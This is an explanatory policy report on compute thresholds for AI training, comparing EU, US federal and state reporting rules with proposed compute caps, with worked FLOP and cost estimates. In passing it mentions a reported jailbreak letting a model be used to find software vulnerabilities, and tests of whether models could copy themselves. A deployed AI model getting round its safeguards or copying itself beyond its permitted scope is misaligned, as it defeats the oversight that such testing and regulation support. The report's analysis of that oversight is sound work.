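# Reporting thresholds for large AI training runs, compared with compute caps

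## What a training-compute threshold is and what a law can attach to it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A training-compute threshold is a number of operations, set in law, above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines such a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone above a fixed value of a measured quantity receives more scrutiny. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. Developers above these thresholds must provide information, and in the EU they must also do safety work, but they may continue training. Some researchers and campaigners want to use the same kind of threshold as a compute cap, a legal maximum that nobody may exceed.

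The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A count of FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU threshold.

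### Estimating training compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts as the model works through text. The text comes cut into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four operations more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

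C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for large models with the standard "dense" design, which use the whole network for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. For those, P is usually the number of *active* parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that tabulates the compute of open models.

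Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the US state threshold. Training the same model on 45 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both. The first case is close to that of Meta's largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

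Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which of its parameters are counted. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that its 2026 model V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Using active parameters, the formula gives about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly 6% below the EU threshold. Using all 1.6 trillion, it would give 3.1 × 10^26, well above every threshold now in law.

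The total also depends on which stages of training are counted. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run over a huge body of text, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and is impractical to re-measure for every new version. EU law counts the later stages too. For a model as close to the line as V4 Pro, those stages could determine whether it crosses the threshold. The 1% figure is from 2024, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, found that newer training methods had blurred the boundary between the stages.

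### What a run of this size costs

A developer can also calculate total compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method. The hardware method has the advantage of making the training run's price easy to calculate.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated in March 2024 how much training runs of those sizes would cost. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic at about 2,000 trillion operations per second, 40% efficiency, and a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Each chip then delivers 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $69 million. He added half again for crashes and failed attempts, bringing the totals to about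 $10 million and $104 million.

On the same assumptions, the 4.8 × 10^25 example takes 16.7 million chip-hours, or five weeks on 20,000 chips, and costs about $33 million, excluding failed attempts. Rental prices have changed since, though it is hard to say by how much because the published indexes differ. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 an hour for chips of the H100's generation. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) cites a market median of about $3.39 an hour for the H100 itself. At those prices, the run would cost roughly $27 million to $57 million. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would about double the cost, since the chips run at half the speed. None of these figures includes staff or earlier experiments.

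### From a filing to a cap

If the 4.8 × 10^25 model exceeds a legal threshold, a legislature can impose five quite different consequences on the company that developed it.

The mildest requirement a law can attach to a threshold is a filing, in which the company sends information to a government agency and carries on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the information usually required into four groups: notice before a large run, the state of the company's physical and computer security, its large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of its safety tests. A pure filing rule does not require the company to change its plans, but it may still lead to changes. Writing about the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, Heim and Koessler observed that a duty to report test results pushes companies to run tests, because having none to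 report looks irresponsible.

With public disclosure, the company publishes the information, so customers, journalists, investors and rivals can also read it and act on it. This gives the company more reason to write vaguely, because its rivals will see whatever it reveals about its methods.

Safety duties require the company to do safety work as well as report on it. Under the EU's AI Act, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This costs money and can force changes to the model, but the company still decides whether to train it.

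Under a licensing rule, the regulator decides whether the company may train or release the model. The company must apply for permission and wait for an answer, which may be a refusal. Going ahead without permission is an offence. Under a cap, the company cannot apply for permission to exceed the limit, so it must plan a run that stays under it or not start.

A single law can combine several of these, and a proposal can set them at different compute levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name figures. The caps in those four range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, above which training requires a licence or monitoring. Two of the four would ban training the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP model, and the other two would allow it subject to licensing or monitoring.

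### Compute as a first filter

The more a law requires or prohibits above a compute threshold, the more it matters whether the threshold is in the right place. Requiring a developer to report a harmless model takes some staff time, while prohibiting the model deprives both the developer and everyone who would have used it. Heim and Koessler center their case for compute thresholds on this difference.

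They call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk, but each link is loose. Still, a regulator can use compute early and with little effort. The number of operations can be calculated from a few facts about the model or the hardware, whereas a capability test covers one ability among many and soon goes out of date. The developer can also calculate the figure before training starts, because a run that uses tens of millions of dollars of chip time is planned in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer will typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will exceed the threshold. Test results and user numbers track risk more closely, but they aren't available that early.

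Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to hide or game at this scale. A cloud company can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model or its data. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will, with the same methods, get a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which Heim and Koessler treat as a reason to revise the threshold over time.

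A large training run leaves physical traces that inspectors could find if they looked, but for now the rules depend largely on developers' honesty. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU act nor the US order established an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every run.

Heim and Koessler argue that because training compute is a crude measure, it should trigger requirements that are light and easy to reverse, while burdensome or irreversible ones should wait for better measures. A model that crosses the threshold should therefore trigger a notification, followed by capability tests and a risk assessment. Those test results, not the amount of compute, should determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Heim and Koessler compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency,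 which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the site in depth. They allow some precautions from the start, such as strong security, provided that the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless.

This reasoning clearly supports a filing requirement, and it also supports the testing part of safety duties. It can support a licence if the agency bases its decision on test results. It is a weak basis for a cap on compute alone, because the most final of these requirements would then depend on a crude measure, with no second stage at which a developer could show that its model is harmless.

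People who favour caps can accept most of the premises. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI training worldwide, also treats compute as an indirect proxy for risk, and recommends it partly because it allows early intervention. The disagreement is over whether it is safe to wait for the tests. If a model could do grave harm before anyone has finished evaluating it, or if the tests would miss the danger, a crude measure available in advance may be the only one that can prevent the harm. But if the tests are good enough and come in time, a cap mostly forbids models that would have passed. Heim and Koessler assume that the second stage works, so their argument does not settle this disagreement.

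Erben and colleagues report that pre-training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability, partly because newer models gain ability by doing more computation while answering a question. They would now use a threshold mainly to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly concludes that training compute remains useful for screening models at the training stage, but that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to the computation a model uses after training. This is a modest problem for a threshold used as a filter, since a regulator can designate a missed model by other means. It is a larger problem for a cap, because a developer held at the limit can keep improving a model in ways the limit does not cover.

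### Two proposals from 2023

The ideas of pausing large training runs and creating a register for large models both reached a wide public in 2023, less than four months apart. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, was the reference point for both.

The call for a pause came first, in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. This was in effect a temporary cap, but the letter did not specify an amount of compute. Anyone enforcing the pause would soon have needed a compute figure, because a developer can know before training how many operations a run will take but not for certain whether the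 system will be more powerful than GPT-4. The letter did quote OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. As Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time, it did not explain how verification would work.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories did not stop. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to halt them.

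On 12 July, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) made a much smaller request in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them and should first find out who was training the largest models. Developers of models near or slightly above GPT-4's capabilities would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government registry, but would not hand over the model itself. Registration would not necessarily bring other substantive duties for the time being, though the three described it as a foundation for licensing wherever policymakers later saw a need.

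The registry Hadfield and colleagues proposed would have been stronger than a simple filing requirement, because neither customers nor the developer could legally use an unregistered model, and a developer who filed deceptively could lose its registration and its access to the market. Unlike a licensing agency, however, the registry office could not have rejected a model for being dangerous. Hadfield and colleagues expected most of the compliance to come from companies that meant no harm, and they thought part of the registry's benefit would be exposing those who tried to avoid it.

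A year later, Hadfield and other co-authors expanded the plan in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). They proposed that developers also file the compute they had used and the results of their own evaluations, confirm or correct the entry twice a year, and pay fines set as a percentage of turnover if they failed to comply. They ruled out licensing requirements and mandatory standards. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it publicly, so a government relying on this registry alone might not learn of the model until its training was over.

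## The US federal reporting rule of 2023 to 2025, and what replaced it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it lasted less than fifteen months. In section 4.2, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies that were developing very large models or intended to. The government was therefore asking for information while a model was still in training or only planned, at an earlier stage than under the registry plan that McKernon and colleagues published in 2024. Developers who reported could carry on as before, so the order was closer to a pure filing rule than anything the EU or the US states have enacted.

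### Who had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) set provisional thresholds for Commerce to use until it wrote its own. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. At the prices Clark assumed in 2024, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so the biological threshold could apply to a university laboratory whose runs would never come near the general one.

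Owners of large compute clusters also had to report their location and total computing power, even if they trained nothing. The provisional definition covered machines in a single data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. This threshold measured speed, whereas the model thresholds counted total operations. About 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic would reach it, and at 40% efficiency they would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. A developer with 20,000 of the same chips would need about ten weeks, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster. Commerce could therefore have used the cluster reports to identify owners able to train a model of this size quickly, but not all those who would need longer.

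Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers US export controls, proposed a detailed rule on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The Bureau kept the 10^26 threshold and postponed the biological models to a separate survey. It defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler would have left out. For clusters, it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. Under that condition, an owner might have avoided the definition by splitting the chips between two sites joined by a fast link.

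The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China did not have to report. To close part of that gap, Biden separately told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their machines for large training runs.

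The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Meta would not have had to report its largest Llama 3 model. The Bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one employee's time. That is very little compared with the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, which is roughly $70 million at Clark's prices.

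### What a company had to tell, and when

Each quarter, a company above a threshold would have emailed the Bureau a list of the training runs and cluster purchases it planned for the next six months. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven to clarify any unclear one. After filing once, a company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven further quarters before it could stop.

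The questions had to cover four subjects:

- current and planned training, and the physical and computer security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters, which are all that a thief needs to run the model) and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things, and whatever the company had done in response;
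- anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

Until the government published guidance on testing, Biden's order had also required companies to report any test results they had on whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, make biological weapons easier to obtain, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

Six months' notice depends on the company knowing its plans that far ahead, and Erben and colleagues' estimate for the EU threshold was only one to three weeks. Suppose a company decided on 20 April to start a five-week run on 1 May. It would not have to mention the run until 15 July, nearly six weeks after the run ended, and its detailed answers might not arrive until late August. Under the proposed rule, Commerce could have tracked slow, deliberate plans well but sudden changes poorly.

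Developers would not have needed Commerce's approval at any point in this exchange. A developer could start a run on the day it sent the email and keep training while it answered the questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security could insist on complete answers, but the proposal gave it no power to refuse a run, delay one until the developer had finished its tests, or make the developer use less compute. If a company had reported that its model failed every safety test, the Bureau could only have asked more questions under the rule. The proposal contained no safety or reliability standards, although the Bureau's announcement called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". A company's only new duties were to keep track of its plans and to answer the questions. Any further effect would have come from the indirect pressure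 to run tests that Heim and Koessler described.

### The use of the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president ensure US industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand reports and records, inspect premises, take sworn testimony and study an industry's capacity.

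The Bureau therefore presented its rule as a survey of the defence industry. It argued that makers of military vehicles, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that large general-purpose models would improve their products. It said the government needed to know which companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, how well the companies protected them, and what an enemy could do with them. The information would also help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of these models. The legal case for the rule was thus partly a case for more AI development, which made it an awkward basis for a later compute cap.

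The objection to using the Act this way is that it turns a law about supply into a law about safety. Section 705 authorises the government to collect the information it needs to administer the Act, and a permanent quarterly report on whether a commercial chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon does not look much like a study of industrial capacity. In the Bureau's favour, the section is broadly worded and applies to "any person", and the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. Commerce never issued a final rule for a court to review, so the question stayed open. Even on the Bureau's reading, section 705 only lets the government collect information, so it would have needed a different power to forbid a training run.

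Some critics, including the technology policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to the use of compute thresholds (Omaar 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*).

Section 705 of the Act also prohibits the government from publishing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. This secrecy protected trade secrets and gave companies less reason to answer vaguely. Rivals could learn nothing from the filings, so they had no reason to change their own plans in response. Customers and journalists could not use the filings either, and nobody outside the government could tell whether Commerce had acted on what it learned.

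### What Commerce collected before the revocation

Commerce began collecting information without waiting for a final rule. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models of the kind the order described. At least some of them completed it, since the Bureau's September notice exempts companies from reporting again what they had already reported in the survey. The notice does not give the number of companies that replied or any of their answers. Because few models had reached 10^26 operations by then, much of what Commerce received probably concerned plans and security arrangements. There is no public evidence that the survey led any developer to change a training run, but such evidence would be hard to find because the answers are confidential.

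The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. In mid-November, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as not final in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which the rule was meant to carry out. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could order a similar survey without going to Congress. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to remove limits on military uses of its models.

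The federal government dropped a second compute threshold a few months after the first. In its last week in office, the Biden administration had published an export regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes an adjustable compute threshold above which a model came under export control. Developers would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of the Bureau told his enforcement officials not to apply the rule. Neither threshold limited training, but the Diffusion Rule went further than the reporting rule because it allowed the government to restrict where a finished model's weights could go.

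### The voluntary regime of June 2026

For the next year, the federal government learned about unreleased models mainly through agreements with their developers. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine their models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

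By then, models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own had appeared, among them Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the administration was discussing whether to make review before release compulsory. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary process. A developer can offer the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that officials had earlier considered 90 days. The order's section on model access includes a statement that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

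The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decide which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It contains no compute figure, so it can cover a dangerous model trained with modest compute, which the 10^26 threshold would miss. But developers cannot calculate in advance whether a model will be covered, the way they can with a count of operations, and there is little to test until training is well under way. A developer may ask for a ruling on a model still in development, but it has no duty to ask or to disclose that it is planning a model.

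The framework for implementing the order is not public either. The White House finished it in early August and planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the document does not clearly define which models are advanced enough to qualify or what counts as a national security risk, and that it leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Its one real constraint is that during the 30-day review, a company must limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. This is a heavier burden than anything in the 2024 proposal, but it applies only to companies that choose to take part.

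It is unclear how many companies take part. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director did not name them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could have gaps if major developers declined to join, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That might be right because, according to Mondaq's analysis, a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. But applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and expect a decision, while a developer here may feel unable to refuse and yet have no published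 standard to meet.

### Two Anthropic models and the export directive

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government got a model taken offline without using any of these mechanisms. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and had been widely released that week, while only a limited group of users had Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

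The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even within the United States. A company that serves a model to hundreds of millions of people, many of them through other companies' software, cannot easily sort them by nationality. Anthropic did not try to, and switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

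According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that could let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. The company told reporters that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that this did not justify recalling such a widely used product, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported. Two days before the directive, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. Its complaint was that the government had not followed what the company regarded as a fair process based on facts.

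Trump's promise in Executive Order 14409 not to create a licence did not prevent any of this, because it covers only what that section of the order authorises. Export control is a separate power that already existed. Commerce also did not need to know how much compute had gone into the model, because it was acting on a specific fear about that model.

The episode weakens one argument for compute caps, that a government without one would have no way to stop a dangerous model. The government was able to cut off customers' access to this model in an afternoon, but it acted only after the model was trained and on the market. That may be soon enough if the danger lies in public use, but cutting off customers does little if the danger lies in what a model could do inside the company or in the theft of its weights. A cap would apply to every developer before training began and set a limit they could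 all read in advance, but it would also block harmless models of the same size. The directive was selective and left rivals free to keep selling their models, but it came without a published standard.

Export controls might also hinder training. If Commerce barred foreign nationals from accessing a model still in development, a company with many foreign researchers could find it hard to continue the work. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but it applied to finished models. Such a ban would be an unreliable way to limit training, since a company with enough American staff could carry on.

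The abandoned reporting rule might have been more useful in June 2026 than it looked in 2024. It would have sent red-team results to the Bureau that administers export controls. Commerce might then have raised its concern about jailbreaks with Anthropic before the release, based on a written report. The filings would have given Commerce no new power, but they could have informed how it used its existing powers. This would have worked only if the threshold had covered the model and the developer had found the problem and described it honestly.

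### The accord and the auditor deadline

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control: it would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring worked, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

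Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. It acknowledges that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would impose binding duties.

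Deadlines followed on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories and announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The White House announced the 31 December deadline, but no law requires companies to meet it.

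The accord covers only companies that sign it, regardless of how much compute they use. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the government test its models, is not among the six signatories. The auditors may see more than Commerce would have seen in 2024, since they are supposed to examine a company's controls directly instead of relying on its written answers. However, their reports go to the company's board, and the accord does not require the company to send them to the government. If an auditor concludes that a training run should stop, the company that hired the auditor will decide whether to stop it.

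## The EU's notification rule and how a declared figure can be checked

The EU still has a compulsory reporting rule like the one the United States abandoned in January 2025. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a very large general-purpose model to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office. The rule applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it covers Chinese developers that the US rule would have missed.

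### From the threshold to the notification

Article 51 classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Since that is hard to judge in advance, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The current wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission change this figure without a new Act. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because they thought the lower figure would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission has not raised it.

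The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how it will enforce the Act, but do not bind developers. Under them, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather does not qualify. A model trained only on DNA sequences, for which Biden's order set its lowest threshold, would probably fall outside the EU rule.

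The European Commission's official consolidated text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate total training compute before pre-training starts and notify if the estimate is above 10^25. If it is below, they should keep tracking their compute in case the total later passes the threshold.

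The Act does not define when a developer "knows". Erben and colleagues listed the points at which it might. Three to twelve months before training, a company planning its data centres has only a rough idea of the model's size. Two to six weeks before, it is running small experiments to settle the design. In the last days or weeks, it commits chips to a final configuration. Erben and colleagues would start the notification period at this last stage, because the estimate is reliable by then and the company has not yet spent most of the money.

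Suppose a developer commits its chips on 1 March to a five-week run that starts on 8 March. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, a week into the run. The Commission would have less warning than the six months Commerce wanted for planned runs, but a developer could not wait a whole quarter to report a sudden decision.

The first notification can be very short. The guidelines ask for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the developer calculated it. Erben and colleagues wanted the developer to add the number and type of chips, their expected efficiency, the model's basic design and the planned length of the run, so that officials could redo the calculation. They also proposed further filings after training and once the model is final, because developers can say little about a model's risks before it exists.

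### Arguing against the classification

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, which before training would mostly be forecasts of test scores and details of the design and data. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the developer cannot rely on its safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

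The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A developer whose model is just above 10^25 therefore has a better case in late 2026 than it would have had in 2024. This lets the EU rule correct for compute being a crude measure, at least when a developer thinks the argument is worth making.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. This power matters most for efficient models that match the leading ones with less compute. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the developer.

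Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The notifications are confidential. Rivals can learn from such a list that a model has been classified, but not its size or how its developer trained it. If a well-known model is missing from the list, outsiders can ask why.

### The duties that follow

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, including those far below 10^25. The developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires companies based outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

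Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and secure both the models and their hardware. The tests must include attempts to make the model misbehave, and the risk assessment must cover the model's development as well as its sale and use. The European Commission expects this work to begin with the large pre-training run and continue for as long as the model is in use. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta has not signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions.

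These duties are the same for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations as for one trained with a hundred times more. The Act sets no limit on training compute, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval to start a run or to double its length halfway through. The Commission can demand safeguards, restrict sales or recall a model from the European market, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would use those powers because a model was dangerous or a developer had broken its duties.

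The rule has a gap for models that a developer trains but does not sell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that dangerous models still in internal testing may therefore escape the duties. The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap. A developer that plans to sell a model must notify before training ends, and internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. But a company that trained a model outside Europe purely to speed up its own research might have nothing to notify.

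### Which computation counts

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which the European Commission interprets as all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model) that isn't publicly available. Discarded synthetic data also counts, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must include the compute for all 100.

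This can add up to a lot. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, against six for training on one. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to write ten trillion tokens, then trains a model of the same size on the best one trillion:

- generating the data: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 operations
- training on the part it keeps: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^24 operations

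The total is 1.04 × 10^25, enough to cross the EU threshold before the developer counts any other training. More than three quarters of that compute goes to generating the data. Erben and colleagues would count this share separately from training, because a developer can store the data and use it for several models, and because the compute per useful sample depends on how many samples the developer discards. Their approach is easier to apply, but the Commission's makes it harder to move a large part of the compute outside the count.

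Developers can leave out of the count safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers. They can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A company could in principle train a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations, keep it private, and sell a small imitation whose own count is below 10^25. The Commission might count both as stages of one model, because its guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the same model's life. The guidelines do not settle how that rule interacts with the exclusion for distillation.

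The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a model reported just below the threshold of 10^25 operations could actually be above it. The standard formula gives about 9.4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. With a 30% margin of error, the true total could be anywhere from 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. Generating about six trillion tokens of private synthetic data, using a model with as many active parameters as V4 Pro, would add enough compute to reach the threshold.

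A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a systemic-risk model trained with 4.8 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 1.6 × 10^25. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the cutoff for a systemic-risk model is a third of the threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the applicable cutoff for a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

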